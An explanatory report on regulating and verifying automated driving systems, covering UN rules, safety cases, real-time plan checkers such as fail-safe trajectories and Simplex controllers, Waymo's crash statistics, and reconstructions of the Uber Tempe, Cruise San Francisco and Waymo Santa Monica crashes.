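On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted a UN regulation and a global technical regulation on automated driving systems, because countries belong to different agreements. The UN regulation falls under an agreement whose members approve a type of vehicle before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation falls under an agreement whose members, including the United States, write the agreed requirements into their own law.

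The new rules combine a safety case with audits, simulation, and tests on tracks and public roads. Their benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the pedestrian between the vans, the top claim might be that the car avoids her whenever a competent and careful driver would. The manufacturer would divide this into narrower claims: perception recognises a half-hidden person soon enough, the command reaches the brakes before the deadline, and a fallback takes over if the command doesn't arrive in time. Recorded street scenes could support the first claim, and measurements of delay on a busy computer could support the second. The fallback might be simple enough for a formal proof.

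A safety case can use tests to support claims that have not been proved. Its weakness is that small doubts add up. If the case depends on 20 claims and engineers are 99% sure of each, they should be only about 82% sure that all 20 are true, assuming the doubts are independent. An auditor therefore has to check each piece of evidence and also look for missing claims and mismatched assumptions.

**Response time.** A human benchmark sets a time limit only once someone has specified the human driver. The model driver in the original Regulation No. 157 hits the pedestrian between the vans, while Waymo's NIEON can stop in time, so two manufacturers using these models could present safety cases that look equally sound for very different cars. Because the proposed UN guidance lets manufacturers explain their choice of driver model, the auditors' judgement of that choice is especially important.

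A car required to match a careful driver doesn't have to brake at the same point every time, but variation matters if it makes some runs fail the requirement. A single successful track test can't show whether this happens, and a simulation can show it only if the simulator itself gives consistent results. A useful safety case would therefore report how many times the manufacturer repeated each scenario, how widely the results varied and what share of runs passed.

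UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires manufacturers to manage software updates and check whether an update affects an approved system. Whether a robotic driver's safety evidence still applies after an update depends on the kind of evidence. The RSS proof still applies if the updated planner stays within the same limits. A proof about a neural network covers only the exact parameters that the verifier analysed, so it no longer applies after retraining. Some test results may still apply, because an update may leave most behaviour unchanged, but engineers can't assume that it has. Huang and colleagues' retrained model did better on recordings but worse on the road, which shows the risk of relying on one kind of retest.

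Leahy and colleagues would like future systems to recognise when a change has weakened their original verification, and perhaps to rerun the tests. They point out that someone would then have to verify the re-verification software.

### A test with a pass mark or an argument without one

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), plans objective, repeatable performance tests for robotic drivers. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles rather than wait for approval, so they and the regulator need to be able to run the same test and get the same result. A braking test therefore has to specify details such as the speed, the road surface, the dummy pedestrian and when it starts to move.

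If a car behaves inconsistently, a repeatable test can still give different verdicts by chance. Suppose a car fails a scenario in 5% of runs. It has a 60% chance of passing ten runs in a row at the manufacturer's track and a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs by the regulator, even if both follow the procedure correctly. An objective standard for such a car has to state the number of runs and the number of failures allowed.

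With a fixed test, everyone knows what counts as a pass, and a company can't explain away a collision with a dummy. But a company could train a learned model on thousands of simulated copies of the official scenario, and the model could do well there without becoming much better at recognising people elsewhere. Regulators could reduce this problem by publishing the range of speeds, distances and clothing but drawing the exact values at random on the day of the test.

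Supporters of safety cases can argue that no practical list of tests covers everything a complex model may meet on the road. A manufacturer knows where its system is weak and can focus its evidence there, whereas a uniform test might measure something that every car does well. The manufacturer can also make a safety case for a new type of model without waiting for regulators to write a new test.

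A safety case has no clear pass mark. "Safe enough" might mean one accident in a million hours to one assessor and one in ten million to another. Even if assessors agree on a figure, someone has to judge whether the evidence supports it. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement for fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take three million hours without an accident. A hundred cars driving twelve hours a day would need almost seven years, and all that time they would be on the road without having been shown to meet the requirement. The manufacturer therefore has to argue from indirect evidence, much of which it selects itself.

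Fixed tests and safety cases can be used together. The tests set a minimum, so a car that hits a clearly visible dummy should fail, however persuasive its documents are. The safety case covers what the tests leave out. For example, even if a car passes every official test, its safety case still needs to explain why it would also stop for a person in a wheelchair between two vans at dusk.

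## Safety checks that run while the car is driving

Nobody can yet verify a large driving model for every situation it might meet, but a car follows only one plan at a time. Engineers can therefore leave the planner unverified and have a much simpler program check each plan before the car follows it. The checker doesn't depend on how the planner works, so the same checker can be used whether the planner is a handful of rules or a network with billions of parameters. Each check has to finish within a fraction of a second, and the car needs a safe fallback for when the checker rejects a plan or finishes late.

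### One cycle and one missed deadline

Suppose a car at 50 km/h gets a new plan every 100 ms, and a visible pedestrian is standing at the kerb 25 metres ahead. The planner proposes driving past her. The checker calculates her reachable set, which contains every position she could occupy at each future moment under stated limits on her movement. If her top speed is set at 2 m/s, the set extends 2 metres from her after one second and 4 metres after two. The car would reach her in 1.8 seconds, and by then the set covers the car's lane.

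Rejecting the plan for this reason would stop the car at every occupied kerb, so the checker approves only the beginning of the plan. It attaches a fail-safe trajectory that leads from there to a safe stop and stays clear of every reachable set. Here, the car could drive on for 100 ms and then brake at 7 m/s², stopping about 10 metres before the pedestrian.

The car adopts this combined plan only if the check succeeds before the cycle ends. Otherwise, it keeps following the last plan that passed, including that plan's fail-safe part. In the table, the check of plan C takes too long.

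| Time | What the car does | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 ms | drives on under plan A | approves plan B after 80 ms |
| 100–200 ms | drives on under plan B | has not finished with plan C by 200 ms |
| 200–300 ms | brakes under the fail-safe part of plan B | drops plan C and approves plan D after 70 ms |
| 300–400 ms | drives on under plan D | checks plan E |

The missed deadline slows the car by 2.5 km/h and gives the passengers a slight jolt. It doesn't endanger the pedestrian, because a late answer has the same effect as a rejection. Even the checker can therefore be late occasionally. Only the small program that stores the approved plan and sends it to the brakes and steering must never be late.

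The car can avoid most of these jolts by starting the fail-safe trajectory as late as possible, which here is at the 0.81-second deadline. Several checks in a row can then fail before it has to brake. Even Alpamayo 1.5 without FlashDrive, which takes 0.717 seconds, could finish just before the deadline. If the pedestrian were 20 metres away, the car would have to start braking after 0.45 seconds, before the model had finished. If the checker works, a slow planner mainly makes the ride slower and less comfortable.

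### Why safety carries over from cycle to cycle

Pek and Althoff justify this design by induction in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. They show that the car is safe at the start, and that if it is safe in one cycle, it is safe in the next. "Safe" here means the car has an approved plan that will never lead to a collision as long as the checker's assumptions hold.

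The car starts at a standstill with an approved plan to stay there. In each later cycle, a new plan replaces the approved one if it passes the check in time. If it fails or comes late, the car keeps the old plan. The car therefore always has an approved plan, however long the drive.

The old plan remains valid because its check already covered every movement the pedestrian might make in the meantime. New sensor readings can rule out some of those movements, but they can't add any unless she exceeds the assumed limits.

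Pek and Althoff also require every fail-safe trajectory to end in an "invariably safe" state, from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. Without this requirement, a path could be free of collisions for five seconds and then leave the car at 50 km/h a metre from a wall. Standing still in a permitted place is invariably safe, as is driving far enough behind another vehicle to be able to brake or swerve in time whenever it brakes. In earlier work, Pek and Althoff showed how to approximate the set of these states in a time that grows in proportion to the number of road users.

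*Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2020) applies the same principle to small robots. A new safe path or a stopping manoeuvre must be ready before the robot finishes the old one. The method calculates the robot's reachable sets beforehand, including its errors in following a path, so while driving the robot only has to work out which stored manoeuvres the obstacles rule out. One robot replanned every 0.5 seconds and the other every 0.375 seconds, and the method was safe in thousands of simulations and dozens of real runs. However, the robots travelled at no more than 1.5 m/s, and none of the obstacles moved.

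### Tests with a car near Munich

Researchers have been trying such checks on real cars for over a decade. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) reports test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) defines the goal as "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey traffic rules. In critical scenes recorded in city traffic, the car followed only safe paths even when its planner ignored other road users.

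Pek and Althoff used a BMW 7 Series for 127 driving experiments, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they deliberately gave it a bad planner, which chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy of another car without reacting to it. After seven seconds, the car switched to its fail-safe trajectory and stopped just in front of the dummy. In other experiments, the car swerved onto the shoulder when a simulated vehicle cut in and braked, and into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian with simulated movement.

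Swerving can be possible when it is too late to brake. The time needed to swerve is roughly

t = √(2d / a) + δ

where d is the sideways distance, a is the sideways acceleration and δ is the delay in the steering. Pek and Althoff used a lane width of 3.5 metres, an acceleration of up to 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, which gives 1.24 seconds. At 50 km/h the car covers 17 metres in that time. They limited braking to 4 m/s², so stopping from the same speed would take 28 metres. With those settings, the car could not stop for a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, but it could steer around her if the next lane was free.

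The checks took 13, 26 and 23 ms in the three experiments that the paper describes in detail. Much of this speed comes from planning forward and sideways motion separately. Each part then becomes a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve without getting stuck on a solution that is only locally best. The software first tests whether braking alone would be enough and plans a swerve only if it wouldn't. This approach can miss manoeuvres that closely combine hard braking and steering, in which case the car falls back on its previous fail-safe trajectory.

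Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on a 17 km route in and around Munich and ran the checks afterwards to find out how often the checker would intervene in ordinary traffic. They made four drives of about 23 minutes each and reported the one with the most interventions. Of 6,157 checks, 101 failed (1.6%). They examined every failure by hand.

| Why the check failed | Failures | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
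|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| The car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | justified |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | justified |
| The prediction left out right-of-way rules | 33 | needless |
| The software missed a fail-safe trajectory that existed | 14 | needless |
| A vehicle ahead drove off the edge of the map | 7 | needless |

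The needless failures add up to about 12 seconds of the drive. A planner that kept its distance would avoid the 26 failures caused by the human driver's habits. But the 18 cases of uncertainty count as justified only because the checker could not rule out a collision, and passengers might well have found them needless too.

The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed it immediately. That seems optimistic, since a car at 50 km/h would lose 15 km/h in under two seconds, and robotaxi riders already complain about unexplained braking.

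In this traffic, predicting other road users took 20 ms on average and planning the fail-safe trajectory took 16 ms, on a processor that the researchers had slowed down to save energy. Both steps would fit into a 100 ms cycle, but these averages don't show how long the slowest checks take. More road users mean more computation, so checks are most likely to be late on busy streets. Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* therefore starts with a coarse model that overestimates where other road users could be. This quickly gives a safe but overcautious answer, which the car can use if time runs out before the checker refines it.

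The planner can be a language model, as in *SanDRA* (2025). The car checks the model's driving decisions against the reachable sets of other vehicles and calculates fail-safe solutions in parallel. It also uses each vehicle's most likely path to narrow the choice of manoeuvres, but the safety guarantee depends only on the full reachable sets.

### A simple controller that takes over

The Munich car calculates a new emergency path in every cycle. The Simplex design instead keeps a second controller ready at all times. A complex, unverified controller normally drives, and a switch hands over to a simple, trusted one when danger approaches. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor with a second steering wheel and brakes. The switch must act while the trusted controller can still prevent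 a collision, but if it acts too readily, the complex controller hardly ever drives.

Musau and colleagues tested the design on one-tenth-scale model racing cars, in simulation and on real hardware. Twenty times a second, their checker calculates where the car could be over the next second if it keeps following the current command, and encloses these positions in boxes. If no box touches an obstacle, a wall or the predicted path of another car, the command is safe. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over and keeps control until the complex one has produced safe commands for 1.5 seconds.

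The checker has 25 ms of each 50 ms cycle. Its first boxes are large, so they may touch an obstacle that the car would miss. It then halves the time step to get a tighter fit, which roughly doubles the work, and repeats this until it estimates that there isn't enough time for another round. The estimate is sometimes wrong, partly because the checker ran on ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee when a program will run. On average, between 0% and 2.8% of checks overran their time limit, depending on the computer and settings.

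Musau and colleagues tested three controllers in simulation at different speeds, with and without obstacles, for 60 one-minute runs each. The totals below come from adding up their results.

| Controller | Runs with a collision, alone | Runs with a collision, with Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network that steers from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
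| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Simplex clearly helped the first two controllers, but the neural network still collided in a fifth of its runs. The researchers had not verified the trusted controller, a slower version of the one that steers towards the widest gap. They also assumed that other cars would keep their current speed and direction, which makes the safety check much weaker than one that allows for every legal movement. In later experiments, checking more than one second ahead eliminated the remaining collisions, but the trusted controller then drove far more of the time.

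Adding a safety controller doesn't automatically make a car safer. All ten collisions in the last row happened at the lowest speed, in a setting where the controller had none on its own. The paper doesn't explain them, but the opposing cars may have run into the car. They continued at 0.5 m/s, while the trusted controller drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops half a metre from an obstacle.

### Checking program logic in real time

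Model checking searches every possible sequence of steps in a system for one that breaks a rule, so it suits discrete decisions, such as whether to turn, reverse or stop. Reachability checks, by contrast, deal with positions and speeds. Standard model-checking tools are usually too slow for a moving vehicle. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project that connected the model checker SPIN to a simulated car. Each plan took about 3 seconds, of which the search took only about 20 ms. The rest went into preparing the model and passing data between programs.

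Chandler and colleagues built a small model checker into a robot's code to find plans rather than approve them. The checker tries to prove that no sequence of moves gets past the obstacle. If it finds a sequence that does, the robot uses this counterexample as its plan. The model contains only a snapshot of the robot's immediate surroundings, which keeps the search short. Without a powerful computer, the robot can plan several moves ahead, which helps it get out of dead ends. However, the method is far from ready for use on streets because it assumes that nothing else moves and that errors in the sensors and motors stay within set bounds.

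*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes an even simpler check. The robot inspects nuclear sites using unverified navigation software. A separate program watches the distance readings and must stop the robot when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The researchers used a model checker to explore every possible run of this program and a proof tool to verify the code that connects it to the robot. They then tested the whole system in simulation and in a laboratory.

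The proofs cover the decision to stop, but not the processing of the sensor data, the software that carries the messages or the safety of the robot as a whole. A robot travelling at 1 m/s covers 5 cm in 50 ms, so a correct decision could still come too late. A car would need a safety distance that depends on its speed, delay and brakes, which is again a problem for the reachability checks.

### Obstacles that the car can't see

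Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects an obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. If perception misses a pedestrian, the checker has no reachable set for her and approves a path straight through her. If perception reports a shadow or an empty bag as a solid object, the checker correctly makes the car stop. A planner that turns camera images directly into a path needs a separate perception system to give the checker its list of objects. If the planner and the perception system use the same cameras, they may miss the same person.

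A safety checker can account for vehicles that may be hidden from the car's sensors. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) describes a checker that finds the places where a lane disappears from view and a vehicle with right of way could emerge. At each one it adds a virtual vehicle, which may have any position along the edge of the view and any speed up to a maximum such as 110% of the speed limit. The checker calculates one reachable set covering all these possibilities. The car must always be able to avoid this set, so it slows down before a blind junction even if nobody is there. The paper tests the method in three simulated scenes. The method relies on an accurate map, an accurate estimate of the car's position, and correct detection of both visible obstacles and hidden areas.

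Applying the same idea to the pedestrian between the vans shows how much such caution would slow a car. Suppose a hidden person is 1.5 metres to the side of the car's path and could walk at 2 m/s, reaching the path in 0.75 seconds. A car that responds in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 16 km/h or less. With 3 metres of clearance, it could travel at 35 km/h. A city car that assumed a person in every gap would spend much of its time driving very slowly past parked vehicles.

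Allowing for measurement errors has a similar drawback. Musau and colleagues increased the assumed uncertainty about how their model car responds to commands and recorded how often its neural network, rather than the safety controller, was allowed to drive. When they gave the car its exact position, the network's share fell from 80% of the time with no uncertainty to 38% with 45% uncertainty. When the car had to estimate its position, the share fell from 77% to less than 2%.

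### People who move faster than expected

A reachable set covers only movements within its assumed limits. Pek and Althoff's settings for pedestrians allow a top speed of 2 m/s and an acceleration of 0.6 m/s². At that acceleration, a person starting from a standstill would move only 0.3 metres in the first second, and many people step off a kerb faster than that. A running child would also exceed the assumed top speed. The safety guarantee does not apply to people who exceed these limits, although the car might still avoid them.

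Higher limits would cover these people but enlarge every set. If pedestrians could run at 4 m/s in any direction, the car would have to allow for everyone within 8 metres of its path over the next two seconds. On a busy pavement, that could leave it with no approved way to move off.

Pek and Althoff predict only legal movements by other vehicles, though their prediction can adjust once a particular driver breaks the rules. They argue that if a collision happens, the car's operator can show that someone else was breaking the rules. Such evidence is useful in court but doesn't help an injured passenger or a child who ran into the road. RSS uses the same restriction to legal movements for following distances.

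Right-of-way rules were missing from the prediction in 33 of the 54 needless failures in Munich. In one scene, the checker's prediction included the possibility that an oncoming vehicle would turn across the car's path, even though that vehicle was required to give way. Adding the rule would let the car carry on without needless braking, but the car would then rely on other drivers to give way and would have no guarantee of safety if one didn't.

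### When stopping is dangerous

Most fail-safe trajectories end with the car stopped. Stopping is sensible on a quiet street but not on a level crossing, in a tunnel or just beyond a bend on a fast road. Pek and Althoff therefore require the car to stop in suitable areas, which someone has to mark on the map. A stopped car can also strand its passengers or block an ambulance.

As long as the car stays in its lane, Pek and Althoff's planner doesn't check whether a following driver has enough room, because traffic law requires that driver to keep a safe distance. But drivers don't always do so. In the same drives near Munich, the human driver's failure to keep a safe distance caused 26 of the 101 failed checks. If a driver like that is behind a robotic car that brakes needlessly, the car's fail-safe trajectory can cause a collision, even if the law blames the other driver.

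Engineers can reduce the risk by having the car brake gently at first when there is time, as Pek and Althoff's planner does, and by giving it fallbacks other than an immediate stop. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each driving behaviour to supply both a planned path and a fail-safe path. A checker tests the planned path against traffic rules and the vehicle's physical limits, and the fail-safe path against the worst that other road users could do. If a behaviour fails or becomes too risky, fallback layers take over, but the last layer must still bring the car to a safe place.

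### Plans with more than one future

Da (2022) argues in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* that many reachability checks are too strict. Suppose a car is trying to overtake a slower one in the next lane. The slower car might stay in its lane or change lanes, so within a few seconds its reachable set covers both lanes and leaves no free path past it. The overtaking car has to brake and stay behind. A human driver knows that the slower car can't be in both lanes at once and that there will be time to see which one it takes.

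Da points out that a typical car follows only the first 100 ms of a ten-second plan before it gets a new one, so the last nine seconds don't need to be checked against every possible event. Pek and Althoff's method already avoids part of this problem, because only the fail-safe path has to be clear of all the reachable sets. But that single path must still work whatever the other car does.

Da would instead have the checker approve a strategy, with one path for each possible future. Each path only has to be safe in its own future. The paths must also be identical until the car has had time to process its sensor data and tell the futures apart, so they have to stay identical for longer if the computer is slower. Da proves that a car following such a strategy won't collide, as long as one of the predicted futures comes true.

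The strategy also depends on working sensors. A car whose sensors fail halfway through can't tell which future it is in, but it can still follow a stored fail-safe trajectory, which needs no new information. Da acknowledges this limitation and recommends keeping a fallback for such faults.

Contingency planning means planning separate responses in advance. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews two kinds. Reactive methods, such as Simplex, respond after the car has detected a fault or recognised what another driver is doing. Proactive methods prepare for several possibilities while the outcome is still uncertain. With these, the car follows a shared path at first, then takes the branch that fits what happens.

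For example, the car can gain time to decide, without a faster computer, by slowing down while it waits to see whether the pedestrian at the kerb will step out. At a steady 50 km/h, it has 0.81 seconds before it must brake hard. If it slows gently at 2 m/s², it can wait 1.24 seconds and still stop before reaching her. If she stays where she is, the car has lost 9 km/h and can speed up again.

The number of possible futures limits how quickly a computer can make such plans. This number grows exponentially, as in the searches by Gu and colleagues. If three nearby cars might each cut in or not at ten successive moments, there are already about a billion possible sequences. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an exact solution is intractable, partly because there are so many sequences and partly because chance affects which one occurs. Practical planners save time by looking only a few seconds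 ahead and keeping a small number of branches. This leaves out some futures, so the car may have no prepared response to an unusual one.

Zheng and colleagues recommend combining a branching plan, which can handle ordinary uncertainty smoothly, with a reactive check that stays ready to intervene. They also find that formal guarantees in this field mainly cover physical hazards, such as another vehicle cutting in. Engineers still rely largely on testing for scenes that cause perception errors.

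## Crash statistics and incident reports from public roads

Proofs and checks made while driving depend on assumptions about sensors, software and other road users. Records from public roads show what happens when some of those assumptions fail. Crash statistics cover millions of miles but contain almost nothing about individual decisions. The best incident reports, which cover very few cases, record a car's decisions to a hundredth of a second.

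### Waymo's record and its comparison group

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) on city streets with nobody at the wheel. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, a French article on the company's latest figures, reports 82% fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo's cars and about 1,026 for human drivers. There were 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or roughly three instead of 58.

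Waymo compares its cars with the average driver of a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas. It takes the human crash rates from police reports and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

In the figures through December 2025, people had 3.90 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars had 0.71, which is 82% lower. The human rate includes a correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.65, and Waymo's would be 73% lower. Waymo's rate was 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco (0.77 against 7.47) and 71% lower in Phoenix (0.58 against 1.98), mainly because the human rate was much higher in San Francisco.

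The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even scrapes that a person would never mention to the police. After removing duplicates and non-crashes, the researchers therefore judged which of the remaining 736 crashes, from several companies, a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% met that standard, including 64 that involved Waymo's cars with no human driver.

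| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless distance | 271 million miles, to June 2026 | 50 million miles, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes a person would report | not in the headline figures | 68% fewer |
| Injury crashes | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Serious or fatal crashes | 95% fewer | not given |

The two studies' agreement on injury crashes is reassuring, but they aren't fully independent because both use Waymo's crash reports and mileage. The IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. It found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

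Jacobs points out in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with speed limits below 25 mph (40 km/h), compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower streets tend to be milder. The average driver is also a lenient benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A car can beat that average without matching the competent and careful driver in the UN rules.

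### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

The evidence is strong on injuries and fairly strong on serious injuries. Waymo may have been lucky to have only three serious crashes, but luck alone is very unlikely to have lowered the count from a true figure above nine, and nine is still far below 58.

Deaths are too rare to analyse the same way. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so ordinary driving over Waymo's distance would produce about three deaths. By the rule of three, even a record with no deaths would be consistent with a rate as high as 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the national average. That average also includes fast rural roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets. Clubic reports that Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

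*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a newspaper article, found one death in the year of federal reports on Waymo's cars ending in May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell, and the driver of an oncoming car then hit him and drove away. The death belongs in the statistics, but it isn't evidence that the robotic driver made a bad decision.

### Why crash totals don't reveal late or inconsistent decisions

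Suppose that one decision in a million came a second late. At an average of 25 km/h and ten decisions a second, the fleet would have made about 630 billion decisions over its 437 million km, and about 630,000 of them would have been late. Nearly all of the late decisions would have been harmless because nothing was in the way, so this fault could leave the fleet's count of 185 injury crashes unchanged.

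Long gaps and low speeds give the computer more time, so they can also hide slow decisions. Jacobs writes that Waymo's system "responds consistently", but a crash rate doesn't measure consistency. A car that always brakes a little late could have the same number of crashes as one that usually brakes early but occasionally doesn't brake at all.

Breaking the totals down by crash type helps only slightly. Through December 2025, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 44% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. These 57 front-to-rear crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. If a human driver hit a robotaxi from behind, the cause could be the human's inattention or braking that nobody could have foreseen, and the totals don't distinguish between them.

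The totals also combine many versions of the software, so a fault that one update introduces and a later one removes may barely affect a rate that covers several years. The totals omit every dangerous event that ends without a crash, including most of Waymo's publicised failures in 2026.

### Tempe, 2018: changing labels and a one-second pause

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table is based on the NTSB's accident report.

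| Time before impact | Speed | What the software took her for | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | a vehicle outside its path | carried on |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | an unknown, stationary object | carried on |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | a vehicle, first stationary, then driving along the next lane | carried on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | carried on |
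| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | a bicycle, first stationary, then riding along the next lane | carried on |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | an unknown, stationary object partly in its path | planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | a bicycle in its path | suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | a bicycle in its path | sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It then treated her as stationary or as travelling along her lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. A few consecutive positions would have shown that she was crossing. The software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk unless it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

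Uber deliberately built in the pause to prevent violent braking for false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software held off for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After the pause, the car was designed to brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision altogether, not just to make an impact less severe.

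The failed predictions contributed more to the crash than the pause did. The speeds in the table imply that the car was about 22 metres from her when the pause began. Full braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to about 28 km/h. If the braking had built up at no more than 5 m/s³, however, the car would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, so removing the pause without changing that limit would have achieved little. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in 42 metres even with the limit.

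The human operator, whose job was to intervene, was streaming a television show and looked down until about a second before the impact. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a crash. The car had reported no sensor or system failure on that trip, so a hardware check would have found nothing wrong.

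### San Francisco, October 2023: half a second late, then too quick

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise later released an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and an accompanying technical analysis. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into one timeline.

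| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | 9 km/h | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead |
| −5.3 s | 22 km/h | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and soon stops in the next one, where traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 s | 28 km/h | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 s | 30 km/h | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 s | 31 km/h | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
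| 0 s | 30 km/h | It hits her but registers a side impact |
| 1.78 s | 0 km/h | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | moving off | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 8.8 s | 0 km/h | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

The technical analysis found that the car would not have touched her if it had started to brake as soon as she entered its lane. It had about 0.2 seconds to respond, according to the stopping-distance formula with braking at 7 m/s². It issued its commands after 0.53 seconds. Few people could have responded within 0.2 seconds, and NIEON, Waymo's model of an attentive driver, has a response time of at least 0.63 seconds in rear-end conflicts. But a person might have responded before she entered the lane. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds earlier, in view of the robotaxi's cameras, and Koopman argues that this should have been a warning.

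The car's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. After the collision, it mostly lost track of her. It eventually braked because it detected that the space ahead was occupied, not because it still detected a person there. Faster processing could have made the car brake sooner, but anticipating the danger would have gained far more time.

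The second decision took 0.05 seconds and was much worse. The car mistook the collision for a side impact and began to move out of traffic, which was meant to reduce risk. Remote assistance staff connected within about five seconds, but by then the car was already moving. Waiting for them would have helped here. The car stopped early only because it detected a problem with its own movement. Otherwise, it might have dragged the woman up to 30 metres.

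NHTSA recorded the remedy as a recall of software that could make a car pull over after a crash when it should stay still. As at Tempe, the technical investigators found no hardware or software that had failed to work as designed, but the design was inadequate for the situation.

The case also shows the risk of relying on companies' first accounts. According to Fortune (2024), Cruise initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, without disclosing that it had then dragged her.

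### Santa Monica, January 2026: checking the human comparison

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near a Santa Monica school. She passed between that car and a large SUV in front of it, moved quickly into the opposite lane, and was hit by a driverless Waymo car. She had minor injuries. The crash is similar to the case of the pedestrian between the vans, but at lower speed.

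Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the company's car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge. The car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, confirms the initial speed of 17 mph and the braking. It gives no impact speed, response time or comparison with a human, so the figures of 6 and 14 mph come from Waymo alone. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

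The figures are at least physically plausible. Braking at 7 m/s², a car takes 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph and 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. The model human would therefore have started to brake 2.3 metres later, or 0.3 seconds later at 17 mph. A computer could easily be that much faster than an attentive person. Without the car's data, outsiders can't check when the child became visible or when either driver should have begun to respond.

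The comparison also leaves out the choice of speed. If the simulated human took over only at the start of the conflict, as NIEON does, it was also travelling at 17 mph. A careful parent who knew the street might have been driving more slowly, and Waymo's newer Reference Driver can model such anticipation.

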